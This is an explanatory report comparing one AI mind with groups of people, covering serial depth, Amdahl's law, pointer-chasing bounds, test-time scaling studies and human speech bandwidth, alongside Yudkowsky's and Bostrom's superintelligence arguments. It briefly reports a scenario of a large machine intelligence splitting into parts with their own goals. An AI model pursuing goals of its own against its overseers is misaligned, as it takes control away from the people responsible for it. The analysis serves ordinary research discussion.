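# How serial speed and internal bandwidth could give one AI mind advantages over a group of people

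## What is being compared, and the terms needed

People form groups, such as laboratories and companies, to do tasks too large for one person. A group of a thousand has about a thousand times the brainpower of one member, but it does not think a thousand times as well. Much of what one member works out never reaches the others, because members can share it only by talking and writing. Some work also cannot start until other work has finished, and adding people does not shorten that wait. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that a machine mind could partly avoid both problems, because it might carry out successive steps of thought faster and move information between its own parts much faster than people can by talking.

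This report compares one AI mind with a group of people, which is a harder test than comparing it with one person. An AI system that outthinks every individual alive would still have to deal with firms, universities and states, which already do things that no individual can.

### Serial depth, latency, throughput and bandwidth

Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in a task in which each step needs the result of the one before. Baking a loaf has a serial depth of about four: mix the dough, let it rise, shape it, bake it. A second baker can make a second loaf, but cannot bake the first while it is still flour. If a task has serial depth D, and each step takes a time t, then the shortest possible time for the task is

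T = D × t

however many workers join in. A task of 1,000 dependent steps at an hour a step takes at least 1,000 hours for one worker or for a million. Someone may find a method with fewer dependent steps. Failing that, the only way to finish sooner is to raise serial speed, the number of dependent steps of thought a mind completes per unit of clock time. A mind with ten times the serial speed needs 100 hours. Its speedup, the baseline time divided by the new time, is ten. Parallel work is work that several workers can do at the same time on separate parts, and there extra people do help.

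Latency is the delay before one result arrives, such as the wait between ordering a coffee and getting it. Throughput is the total number of results per unit of time, such as the number of coffees the café serves in a morning. A second barista can double the throughput while leaving the wait for a single cup about the same. Similarly, an AI service that produces a million words a second across all its users may still write each answer at a modest pace, so high throughput is not evidence that a single AI mind is fast.

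Bandwidth is the amount of information that can pass between two parts of a system per second. Describing a house's floor plan over the telephone takes many minutes and leads to mistakes, while sending a photograph of it takes about a second.

### The argument of 2013

Eliezer Yudkowsky combined these ideas in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The report is about the "intelligence explosion", an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off a run of rapid improvement. Three of the report's sections are relevant to comparing single minds with groups.

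In the section on speed, Yudkowsky treats time as an economic resource, "the ability for events to happen one after another". For example, nobody could invent the transistor until somebody had discovered electricity and told others about it. As evidence that research works this way, Yudkowsky notes that the chip maker Intel had not doubled its research staff to get new chips twice as fast. Intel spent about 17% of its sales on research, so it could have done this with some strain. Yudkowsky infers that Intel expected its main gains from discoveries that had to follow earlier ones. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Intel may instead have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere, an explanation Yudkowsky attributes to a colleague.

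Computers have a great deal of serial depth. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, at one utterance every five seconds, the conversation would be about 10¹² statements long. A 2013 processor could perform about 10¹⁴ steps in sequence in a day. Yudkowsky concedes that a multiplication is a much smaller step than a remark, so the figures compare the lengths of the chains, not the amount of thought in them. Neurons fire at most a couple of hundred times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Yudkowsky concludes from this that physics allows thinking at least a million times faster than ours, which is fast enough to fit a year of human thought into 31 seconds.

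The section on population discusses bandwidth. A mind that cannot copy its internal picture of a problem into another mind has to send a description, and the receiver has to work to rebuild the picture. Yudkowsky's main example is Garry Kasparov's victory in a 1999 chess game against thousands of people on the internet. He also claims, more broadly, that human science gains much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. He considers three explanations: problems may be getting harder about as fast as fields hire, science may be inherently serial, leaving extra people with little to do, or human institutions may waste most of what extra people could contribute.

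These are competing explanations of the same evidence, and they have different implications for AI. Yudkowsky notes that if problems are getting harder or science is serial, a growing population of AI systems would face the same limit. If science is serial, though, a faster mind would still have an advantage. If institutions waste the effort, a mind with better internal connections would have an advantage even at human speed. Yudkowsky leans towards the waste explanation, but admits that the sociology of science is not his field.

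The section on efficiency makes a crude estimate of humanity's computing power. Seven billion people, with 10¹¹ neurons each, 1,000 synapses per neuron and 100 firings a second, come to roughly 10²⁶ operations per second. Yudkowsky argues that an AI project could compete with humanity using less than this. Most people are not scientists, and scientists sleep, attend to other business and spend decades in school learning what others already know. Because they communicate by speech, many of them also repeat the same work. Yudkowsky therefore suspects that a moderately well-funded project could obtain as much computing power as humanity applies to a given scientific problem. He can't establish this more firmly because he gives no numbers for most of these factors.

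A more abstract argument comes from computer science. A fast processor can imitate several slow ones by taking their jobs in turn, but the reverse is not always possible. Splitting one processor into ten parts with narrow links between them never improves its performance on any problem and makes it much worse on many. This argument is sound, but it assumes both sides have the same total computing power. A large group of people may have far more than the AI system, and the comparison then depends on how much of that surplus the group loses.

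Yudkowsky does not base the case for superintelligence on speed. He writes in the report that "sped-up humans would not constitute superintelligences", and adds that the species that dominates the planet is not the one with the fastest neurons. He informally ranks more minds as worth least, larger or faster minds as worth more, and better designed minds as worth most. He also doubts that faster hardware would be a key continuing factor in an intelligence explosion. So someone can accept all the claims about speed and bandwidth and still reject the intelligence explosion, or the other way round.

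### Bostrom's three forms and Sotala's list

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the standard vocabulary, which the reading-group post *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and works best on tasks that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do work that other animals cannot.

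EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* gives Bostrom's condition for the collective form, which is that its performance across many very general domains must vastly exceed that of any current cognitive system. Present-day companies do not meet this condition. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* describes them as strong examples of collective intelligence, but superintelligent only in a limited sense.

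*Superintelligence 5* argues that a fast mind can do most of what a group can. A group needs a task that can be divided, has more communication overhead, and has no member who runs as fast as the fast mind. For example, a person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. The post considers the objection that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, and replies that one fast system could use different approaches at different times. That works if the system has those approaches, but speed alone does not correct a blind spot.

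Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) lists advantages that any mind running on a computer might have over people, five of which are relevant here.

| Advantage in Sotala's list | What it would consist of | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Serial speed | More thoughts in the same clock time | Hardware that is faster in sequence |
| Copying | A trained worker at once, against two or three decades to raise and educate a person | Enough hardware to run the copies |
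| Co-operation | Copies with one shared goal and no private interests | Minds that designers can shape |
| Communication | Similar concepts on both sides, more information per second, perhaps direct exchange of thoughts | Minds that designers can understand and modify |
| Skill transfer | One mind learns a skill and hands it to the rest | Skills that come in separable modules |

Small differences in speed add up. Sotala estimates that a mind only 10% faster gains more than a month in a year. Human organisations can match some of the advantages of parallel power by hiring more people, but hiring does not increase their serial speed. Sotala also warns that recent growth in computing power had come mostly from running more processors in parallel. That kind of growth might let an AI system consider more at once without making it faster.

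Bostrom's list of advantages, reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, overlaps with Sotala's and adds a restriction on sharing memories. Digital minds could swap memories as data files, so a billion copies might all know by the end of an hour what any one of them had learned during it. But the memories would need a standard format, so two AI systems that developed their concepts separately could not simply exchange memories.

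### How a language model runs

Both lists predate the systems that now make the question practical. Most of these are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A language model first cuts its input into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. It converts each token into a list of numbers, which is then revised by a series of layers, commonly several dozen. The list at a given layer is the token's hidden state. Its numbers, typically thousands of them, can reflect much more than the word itself, such as what a pronoun refers to or whether the sentence is part of a joke.

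At each layer the model also uses information from earlier tokens. For every token so far, it stores two more lists of numbers per layer, the keys and the values, in what is called the KV cache. The keys determine which earlier tokens matter to the current one, and the values carry the information it takes from them. When the model processes a token near the end of a long document, it can therefore use its internal work on a token thousands of places earlier, not only the word itself. The context window, the amount of text the model can consult at once, limits how far back it can reach.

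After the top layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the layers again to get the next one. The model can process the tokens of a question in parallel because they are all available from the start, but when it writes, it can't begin on the 501st token until the program has picked the 500th.

When a model produces a single token, its chain of dependent steps is only about as long as its stack of layers, so it can't solve a problem that needs a longer chain in one pass. It can extend the chain by writing a chain of thought, the text it writes for itself while working towards an answer, because each token becomes input for the next pass. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens of working goes through 100 × 10,000, or a million, layer steps in sequence. Its serial speed depends on how many tokens per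 second it writes in one such chain and how much each token accomplishes.

### When an AI system is a single mind

A single mind is a system whose parts read and write a common internal state, without putting it into words for one another. A person's brain meets this definition, but a committee does not. One running copy of a language model also meets it, even when spread over many chips, because all its layers work on the same hidden states and KV cache.

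A company that offers a model to the public usually loads the same weights (the numbers that training produced) onto many machines and runs thousands of separate instances, each with its own context and cache.

Suppose that two instances of the same model are working for two customers on the same fault in the same piece of software. They have had the same training, but when one finds the cause, the other keeps searching because nothing connects them. A developer who wants them to work together usually has them send each other text. They are then an agent team, several running copies that divide a task and exchange messages, and they face some of the same difficulties as a team of people. Latent communication, which passes hidden states or KV caches between models instead of text, would bring them closer to a single mind.

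The boundary between one mind and a group is a matter of degree. Bostrom suggests that a group of people that kept improving its communication might eventually become one unified intellect. Yudkowsky describes the reverse, in a scenario where any sufficiently large machine intelligence lacks the internal bandwidth to stay unified and splits into parts with their own goals. So "the AI" does not automatically get every advantage in the lists. Copying an AI gives its developer a team, but the benefits of a common internal state belong to a single instance, and some of those benefits are lost if the task is too big for one instance.

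### Five premises

The argument that one AI mind could outdo a large group of people needs five things to be true:

1. Much important work is serial.
2. People lose a great deal when thoughts pass between heads.
3. AI can think faster in sequence than people can.
4. AI can share more information internally than people can share with one another.
5. The outside world does not cancel the gain.

These claims support two separate arguments. The argument from speed relies on the claims about serial work and faster thinking, while the argument from bandwidth relies on those about information lost between people and sharing within one mind. Either argument could fail without undermining the other, but both assume that outside constraints don't cancel the advantage.

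Important work is plausibly serial when each discovery builds on earlier ones, but this is much less likely for work such as testing ten thousand compounds. When work can be divided, a group can offset a faster mind's speed by adding people. People commonly lose information when they communicate, as in handover meetings, but it is less clear how much they lose and whether better tools could recover it.

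*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, renews the claim that machines could think faster than people. It says it would be surprising if deciding whether a neuron fires took well over a thousand transistor switches in series. Because transistors switch so quickly, it predicts that machines will think far faster than people. This argument concerns what hardware could do in principle. A language model does not simulate neurons one by one, and its speed has to be measured. In 2013, Yudkowsky also allowed that the first advanced AI might be slow if it already used a large share of the available computers, and he noted that the serial speed of processors had hardly improved since 2004.

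A single mind has internal sharing by definition, meaning that its parts share information without words. This does not guarantee that the parts use that information well, or that one instance can hold enough of a large problem.

The most concrete objections concern the outside world. Yudkowsky remarks that doubling the speed of every astronomer might only make them twice as frustrated about telescope time. But he also observes that most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep, which suggests that thinking is scarcer there than equipment. That is a fair point about laboratories today, but researchers who thought a hundred times faster would run out of things to do between experiments, and equipment would become the limit. Yudkowsky expects a fast mind to work on getting faster instruments, though he grants that building them takes time. The other obstacle is that the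 people being compared with the AI can use AI too, and a company that gives its staff fast AI systems is no longer the group of unaided people with which the argument began.

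## Which work can be divided and which must be done in order

A group of people can keep up with one fast mind on some tasks but not others, depending mostly on how much of the task has to wait for earlier results. Computer scientists faced the same problem when they began building machines with many processors, and their formulas also apply to people.

### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the basic argument in 1967. Suppose one worker finishes a job in one unit of time. Any number of people can share a fraction p of the job, but only one person at a time can work on the rest, 1 − p. With N workers the shareable part takes p/N, and the other part still takes 1 − p. Dividing the old time by the new gives the speedup:

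S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If nine-tenths of a job can be divided among workers, ten workers finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred finish it 9.2 times as fast, and a thousand 9.9 times as fast. No number of workers can make it ten times as fast, because the tenth that can't be divided still takes a tenth of the original time. In general, if a fraction p of the job can be divided, the speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − p).

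A faster worker speeds up both parts of the job, so a mind that runs at k times normal speed gets a speedup of k whatever p is. Setting S equal to k and solving for N gives the number of ordinary workers needed to keep up with that mind:

N = p / (1/k − (1 − p))

With p still at nine-tenths, nine people can keep up with a mind five times as fast as each of them, but keeping up with a mind nine times as fast takes 81 people. No number of people can keep up with a mind ten times as fast.

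In 1988 John Gustafson, another computer scientist, objected that people who get more processors usually take on bigger problems instead of solving the same ones faster. If the shareable part grows with the workforce, and p now stands for the share of their time that N workers spend on it, they do (1 − p) + pN times as much work as one worker would in the same time. For a thousand workers and p = 0.9 that is about 900, where Amdahl's formula gives 9.9. The formulas don't conflict, because Amdahl's concerns latency and Gustafson's concerns throughput. A fast mind therefore has its clearest advantage when somebody is waiting for one specific result, such as a proof.

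### Work and depth

Most tasks are more tangled than one shareable part and one unshareable part. A more general description uses the work W, which is the total number of unit steps in the task, and the serial depth D. If N workers each complete one step per unit of time, the time T they need lies between two bounds:

max(W/N, D) ≤ T ≤ W/N + D

The lower bound holds because N workers can complete at most N of the W steps at once, and because the D steps in the longest chain must be done in order however many workers there are. For the upper bound, we can sort the steps into D levels, so that each step depends only on steps in earlier levels, and have the workers finish one level before starting the next. A level of w steps takes w/N units of time, rounded up to a whole number, which is less than w/N + 1. Adding up the D levels gives a total of less than W/N + D.

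Take a project with 1,000 person-days of work whose longest chain is 100 days.

| Who does the work | Days needed, at least | Days needed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 people | 100 | 200 |
| 100 people | 100 | 110 |
| A million people | 100 | just over 100 |
| One worker at 50 times normal speed | 20 | 20 |

The fast worker does all 1,000 days of work alone and still needs only a fifth of the time that the best-organised crowd needs. In fact, a lower speed would have been enough. A mind at k times normal speed takes W/k, and it is sure to finish no later than a group of N people if

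k ≥ min(N, W/D)

For this project W/D is 10, so a mind ten times as fast as a person matches a group of any size. W/D is also the average number of people working at once if the project finishes in the shortest possible time.

Now suppose the project has a million person-days of work and the same chain of 100 days, so W/D rises to 10,000. The fast worker needs 20,000 days, or about 55 years, while 10,000 ordinary people need at most 200 days. The fifty-fold speed advantage that was easily enough for the first project is far too small for this one. Copying the fast mind would help if the copies could pass results to one another quickly and easily, but teams of AI agents have trouble with this, as people do.

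How many steps must be done in order depends on the method as well as the task. Someone who adds up 1,024 numbers one after another performs 1,023 additions in sequence. But if 512 people each add one pair, then 256 of them add pairs of the results, and so on, the total is ready after ten rounds. So a task may look serial only because nobody has found a parallel method yet.

The bounds also assume that communication takes no time. In each round of the addition example, half of the people still working have to hand a number to someone else. This is quick when the numbers are small and everybody knows whom to give them to, but communication takes much longer in some other tasks.

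### Pointer chasing

Communication complexity, a branch of computer science, studies how much two parties must tell each other to solve a problem when each holds only part of the information. Its standard example of step-by-step work is pointer chasing, which Christos Papadimitriou and Michael Sipser introduced in the 1980s.

Alice and Bob each hold a list of n numbers, each between 1 and n. Alice looks up entry 1 in her list and finds, say, 7. Bob then looks up entry 7 in his list and finds 52, Alice looks up entry 52 in hers, and so on for k steps. They must then announce the last number or, in some versions, only whether it is odd or even.

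If they take turns naming the number they have found, they need k messages, each about log₂ n bits long. With lists of a million entries and 100 steps, each message is 20 bits and the whole conversation is 2,000 bits, less than a short email.

If Alice and Bob may send only 99 messages, each as long as they like, they must send far more bits in total. Mao, Yang and Zhang (2024) proved in *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination* that the total must grow at least in proportion to n/k + k, even if Alice and Bob only need to be right two times in three. Doubling the length of the lists therefore doubles the n/k part of the minimum, whereas with all 100 messages it adds only one bit to each message. For methods that use no randomness and make no errors, *Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma* (2025) gives a short proof that Alice and Bob need at least n/8 bits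 when they are one message short. Here that is 125,000 bits, more than sixty times the length of the 100-message conversation.

Alice and Bob can save one message by using a method that Mao and colleagues credit to Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson. At the start, each sends the other a random selection of 10n/k entries from their own list. The chase will probably land on one of these entries at some point, and because the other player already knows it, they can skip a turn. In the example, each would send 100,000 entries, about four million bits between them, to save one 20-bit message.

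*Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (Fischer, Oshman and colleagues, 2025) showed that the penalty almost disappears once the number of steps, k, passes the square root of n, which is 1,000 for lists of a million. It also proved that no method can do much better than the ordinary chase, even with unlimited messages. With 10,000 steps, the random selection adds only about 40,000 bits to the 200,000 that the ordinary chase needs, but it saves only about one of the 10,000 messages. To skip half of them in the same way, the players would have to send each other a large part of both lists.

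A firm's engineers and lawyers may each know half of what a decision requires. If they meet once a week and the question has to pass between them 100 times, the decision takes almost two years, unless one side learns much of what the other knows. A single mind that knows both fields doesn't have to wait for meetings.

However, the theorem measures the penalty in bits, and bits are quick to send when the knowledge is already on a computer. Both million-entry lists together take up about five megabytes, which takes seconds to send. The penalty matters most for knowledge in people's heads, because they can't send that as a file.

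### One long chain or many short ones

Researchers can run an experiment on language models that they can't run on people. They fix the number of tokens a model may write and have it use them either on one long chain of thought or on many separate short ones. Both are forms of test-time scaling, which means using more computation when a model answers a question instead of when it is trained. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) defines sequential scaling as working on at most one unfinished text at a time. In parallel scaling, the model writes several independent answers, and a majority vote or a judge picks one. No information passes between the answers as they are written, so these experiments compare one thinker with a group whose members work separately, and a team whose members talk could do better than that group.

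Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, chose a task that rewards long chains of thought. They gave a model a shuffled list of connections between points and asked which of two destinations was reachable from the start. In the simplest version, the points form two separate paths, each L connections long. Their analysis of this case simplifies a chain of thought to a series of look-ups, each of which finds the neighbours of one point. L − 1 look-ups are always enough to find the answer. With (L − 2)/2 or fewer, the answer is right exactly half the time, so a vote among many such answers does no better than chance.

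A harder version has a series of junctions, each with a short route, a long route and a dead end. They trained small models on it from scratch. A model that had learned only from shortest routes could not see far enough ahead to tell a good turning from a bad one, so it guessed. With d junctions, the chance of guessing the whole route is

1 / (3 × 4^(d−1))

or 1 in 768 for five junctions. If one sample succeeds with probability q, then N samples include at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N, and an even chance takes about 0.69/q samples. That is about 530 samples for five junctions, and every further junction multiplies the number by four. A model trained to write out its whole search, wrong turnings included, found a valid route in every five-junction problem. The model trained on shortest routes found none.

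Three larger models, each with 32 billion weights, followed the same pattern on a similar map. They did no better than chance until they had about 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and voting did not help below that length. Beyond a certain length, extra reasoning helped less and less, and Mirtaheri and colleagues conclude that extra samples are then a better use of computation.

This result is strong evidence against relying on a crowd of isolated guessers, but it does not extend to a group that talks. Suppose 1,024 people each know one street of a long path. In the first round, everyone learns from the next person where that person's street leads, so each knows two streets. After the next round each knows four, and after ten rounds the first person knows where the whole path ends. The short chains failed because they were isolated. A group that talks can greatly reduce the number of steps that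 must be done in order, but everyone has to communicate in every round.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how long a model can carry on without a mistake by having it keep a running total, one of the simplest tasks that must be done step by step. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, then named words and asked for the sum so far. The model needed neither a plan nor outside knowledge. They then tested whether voting could replace written working. They had Gemma 3, a 12-billion-weight model, give many quick answers and took the most common one. The answers used as many tokens in total as one chain of thought would take. Voting improved the results only slightly and fell far short of the chain of thought.

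The likely reason is that voting removes scattered errors but cannot help when almost every voter is wrong. Without written working, the models mostly failed to add even two numbers to the total in one go. Sinha and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that a list of additions could in theory be done in parallel. They therefore repeated their main test, though not the vote, with products of 2 × 2 matrices (small grids of numbers), and without written working no model could multiply even two of them. Matrices can also be multiplied in separate pairs at the same time, so this task is not purely serial either. The tests are better evidence of what the models needed than of how many steps the tasks require in sequence.

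The same experiments exposed a weakness of long chains. If a model gets each step right with probability a and never corrects itself, the number of steps it has an even chance of completing is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(a)

If accuracy stays constant, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, this rises to about 693 steps. Extra speed is worth little on a long task if the model is likely to make a mistake within 69 steps. In practice, accuracy also fell as the models worked, because seeing their own earlier errors led them to make more. Models trained to think before answering did not have this problem. The best of them, GPT-5, could add more than 2,100 numbers in one go with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432.

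### Why the experiments disagree

*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) reports the most one-sided result in favour of long chains. It tested five open models on two sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions. Each model wrote three, six or nine independent answers, then the same number in sequence, where it had to review its earlier work before each new attempt. The sequential method won 43 of 45 comparisons, with one tie and one loss. The largest gap was on the 2025 mathematics problems, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six sequential attempts and 30.0% with six independent ones.

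Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had reported the opposite five months earlier in *Does Thinking More always Help?* When a model tried to stop thinking, they added the word "Wait" to its text to make it continue. One small model answered 82.2% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly after an average of 385 tokens of thinking. Its accuracy rose to 87.3% with about 1,100 tokens, but fell to 70.3% with almost 16,000. When it instead spent a budget of 16,000 tokens on independent answers and a majority vote, it reached about 92%.

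The difference is probably due to the length limit on individual answers. Sharma and Chopra limited each attempt to 4,096 tokens, which is short for a hard competition problem. Some independent answers probably ran out of room, while a model in the sequential condition could continue its unfinished work. Ghosal's models had already finished thinking when the researchers made them go on. The gaps were smaller on the science questions, which fits this explanation. The wording of the instructions can't explain the difference, because Sharma and Chopra's instruction to continue also began with "Wait". Each mathematics set also has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by more than three percentage points.

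How often the model was right to begin with also matters. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, give a simple formula for this. Let b be the share of first answers that are right, r the chance that a revision repairs a wrong answer, and s the chance that it spoils a right one. Revision then changes the score by

(1 − b)r − bs

which is positive only if b < r/(r + s). A model that starts at 82% gains from revising only if it repairs wrong answers at more than 4.5 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. A model that starts at 34% gains even if it spoils right answers almost twice as readily as it repairs wrong ones. Forced rethinking is therefore a poor bet on easy problems and a much better one on hard problems, at least while the model can tell what went wrong.

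Ghosal's group instead attributes the decline to scatter in the model's answers, which increased when the model was forced to think longer. A little scatter can help a model find the right answer, but too much makes it less accurate. This explanation is compatible with the formula, since a model whose answers drift at random will change many right answers to wrong ones. However, the group tested only models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, and larger models may be better at keeping a right answer once they reach it.

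### Tests from 2026

*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares sequential work with independent attempts more fairly, on hard problems. The researchers trained a 36-billion-weight model to solve competition programming problems, check its own solutions and use its criticisms to improve them, then tested it on a separate set of 456 problems. One attempt took about 60,000 tokens and succeeded 34% of the time. With 160,000 tokens, repeated checking and improving reached 49%, while independent attempts reached 45%. The sequential method stayed ahead at every token budget but levelled off near 55%, at about 500,000 tokens. Combining it with 16 independent lines of work raised the score to 61%, using an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem.

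The extra lines of work added six points but used about fifteen times as many tokens. They need not take much longer, though. Each line used about 475,000 tokens, so with enough hardware all 16 could finish in roughly the time one takes. Using both methods therefore makes sense for someone with spare computers and little time.

Parallel attempts also help only when there is a good way to choose between them. Yang and colleagues show this with five inexpensive models. On programming problems, making two attempts and choosing between them with a simple test on the published examples raised the average score by 6.2 percentage points over one attempt, with no losses on any problem. When the models wrote three programs and then judged them, the average fell by 8.6 points, mostly because the judging step often returned no usable choice. Using the simple test to choose from the same sets of three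 programs raised the number of correct submissions from 376 to 453 out of 500.

On longer office tasks that involved operating apps, neither parallel planning nor regular self-review raised the average. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 78 of 160 tasks in a single run, but only 55 when it had to review its progress every two steps. App tasks can't be cleanly retried, because each action changes the situation for the next one.

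These results show little about how much the strongest models would gain from more thinking of either kind, because Yang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 only once per problem, as a standard of comparison. In mathematics, Opus solved 57 of 60 problems with one attempt at each, more than the 52 solved by the best of the cheaper models with several attempts and a judge. Programming was an exception, because Flash already solved 99 of 100 problems on its first try.

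Neither method can grow without limit. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that, among problems a model is unlikely to solve, each additional one solved by parallel sampling often takes exponentially more computation. In a long chain, each new token takes more computation than the last, because a standard language model attends to all the earlier tokens to produce it. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) argues that models able to reason for weeks will need to keep the computation per token fixed, and proposes a way to do so.

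### How serial is research?

These experiments use problems that somebody has already solved and that a model can attempt in minutes or hours. A research field has no known solution from which to measure its depth, meaning the number of steps that must be done in order. Yudkowsky observes that science gains more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. We would expect this in a deep field, but he admits that badly organised groups could also cause it.

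Some features of science suggest long chains of steps that must be done in order. A result often determines which question is worth asking next, so nobody can assign the later questions in advance. Darwin and Wallace independently arrived at natural selection, and Newton and Leibniz at calculus. Once the earlier ideas were in place, a second person working on the problem mainly found the same next step. Doubling the number of people in such a field would produce more duplicate discoveries before it produced much more progress.

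Other research, such as screening compounds, involves searching many places, and people can search them at the same time without waiting for each other. Independent work also produces more variety. Sharma and Chopra had a model write jokes both in independent attempts and by successive revision. The independent attempts covered a wider range of subjects, while the revisions used a richer vocabulary. Jokes are very different from science, but the 16 separate lines of work in the programming experiment helped for a similar reason, since they tried different strategies. A single fast mind would have to produce that variety deliberately.

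Groups can also shorten a chain by guessing ahead. In 2020, vaccine makers began producing doses before trials had shown which vaccines worked. They saved months and accepted that they might have to throw the doses away. This works well for one step. But if every step has three possible outcomes, a group preparing for every outcome five steps ahead has to work on 3⁵, or 243, branches at once. The amount of work grows exponentially with the number of steps, for the same reason as in the map experiment, where short chains had to guess at every junction.

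How much a field's depth matters also depends on how many people work in it. By the condition k ≥ min(N, W/D), a mind as capable as a person and 30 times as fast can match a speciality of 30 people by doing all their work itself, whatever its depth. Many specialities are about that small. If the 30 people waste part of their effort, the mind can match them at a lower speed. Some researchers summarise this loss with a parallelisation exponent.

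In very large fields, depth (D, the longest chain of steps that must be done in order) decides whether one fast mind or the group finishes first. Suppose 100,000 people work on a problem and a mind runs 500 times as fast as any of them. If the total work, W, is 500 times D, the mind finishes at least as soon as the group. If W is 50,000 times D and the group is well organised, the mind takes more than sixty times as long as the group.

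## What is lost when people share thoughts by speech and writing

One person's result rarely reaches the next person complete and at once, although the formulas for dividing work assume it does. For example, a doctor who has watched a patient all night has to hand over to a colleague. She has ten hours of readings in her head, along with the look of the patient's skin and a faint suspicion about one of the drugs. She picks out what seems important, puts it in order and talks for two minutes, or about 320 words. Most of what she noticed goes unsaid, partly because she can't know which details her colleague will need. Her words are also less precise than what she saw, since "a bit breathless" covers many kinds of breathing. Her colleague fills the gaps with memories of other patients, and his picture may differ from hers without either of them noticing.

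People overestimate how closely others share their meanings for words. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a study which found that, among 100 people, there were between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for a common noun such as "penguin", and that each person assumed the others shared his or her meaning.

Speech also has to convey thoughts one sound at a time. In *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, Futrell and Hahn (2025) found in simulations that codes suited to this constraint break a message into roughly independent parts, as words do. Faces are probably hard to describe this way, because their features matter mainly in relation to one another. Describing a face can even impair the speaker's memory of it. When 31 laboratories repeated an experiment testing this, witnesses who described a face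 right after seeing it were 4 percentage points worse at identifying it later than witnesses who didn't describe it. When witnesses in 22 laboratories waited 20 minutes before describing the face, the difference was 16 points.

A picture or diagram works well for shapes and layouts, such as a house's floor plan, but it does much less to convey the doctor's suspicion about the drug, which has no shape to draw.

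### How fast people pass on information

To measure the rate of speech, Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, recorded 170 people reading the same 15 short texts in 17 languages. They counted the syllables each person spoke per second. From large collections of written text, they then worked out how hard each syllable is to predict from the one before it in the same word. A syllable that is one of two equally likely options carries one bit, and one of 256 equally likely options carries eight. Multiplying the two figures gives the rate:

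bits per second = bits per syllable × syllables per second

A syllable carries 4.8 bits of information in Basque and 8.0 in Vietnamese, but people speak the denser languages more slowly. Information rates therefore cluster around an average of 39 bits per second, with a standard deviation of about 5.

This figure is almost certainly too high for ordinary conversation. The calculation ignores how listeners can use the whole sentence and the subject under discussion to predict a syllable. Coupé and colleagues also removed pauses longer than 150 milliseconds, and their speakers read from a text, so they did not have to think of what to say. *Information encoding and transmission profiles of first-language (L1) and second-language (L2) speech* reports that people speaking a second language talk more slowly than native speakers and convey less information per syllable.

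*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives a lower figure of about 13 bits per second for English. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, long ago estimated that English carries only about one bit per character once a reader has the context. The paper gets its figure by multiplying that estimate by the speed of a comfortable presentation, which is 160 words a minute, or about 13 characters a second.

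The same paper applies this kind of reasoning to human behaviour in general. It asks how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task. Hitting a different key counts, but hitting the same key harder does not. In symbols, the information in the behaviour is

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

where H(A) is the uncertainty about the person's actions, in bits, and H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. For an error-free performance the second term is zero. A shuffled pack of cards, for example, can be in about 2²²⁶ different orders, so a champion who memorises one in 12.74 seconds takes in 226 bits at about 18 bits per second.

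| Activity | Bits per second | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 | 1,467 digits in five minutes |
| Typing English | 10 | 120 words a minute |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds |
| Following a spoken presentation | 13 | 160 words a minute |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 18 | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds |
| Reading English | 28–45 | 7 to 9 letters per glance |

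Zheng and Meister summarize these results as a rate of roughly 10 bits per second, while the senses receive about a billion bits per second. The figure for reading seems too high. Xie and Alanwar give 238 words a minute as the normal reading speed for non-fiction, which is about 20 characters a second. Reading is therefore perhaps one and a half times as fast as listening.

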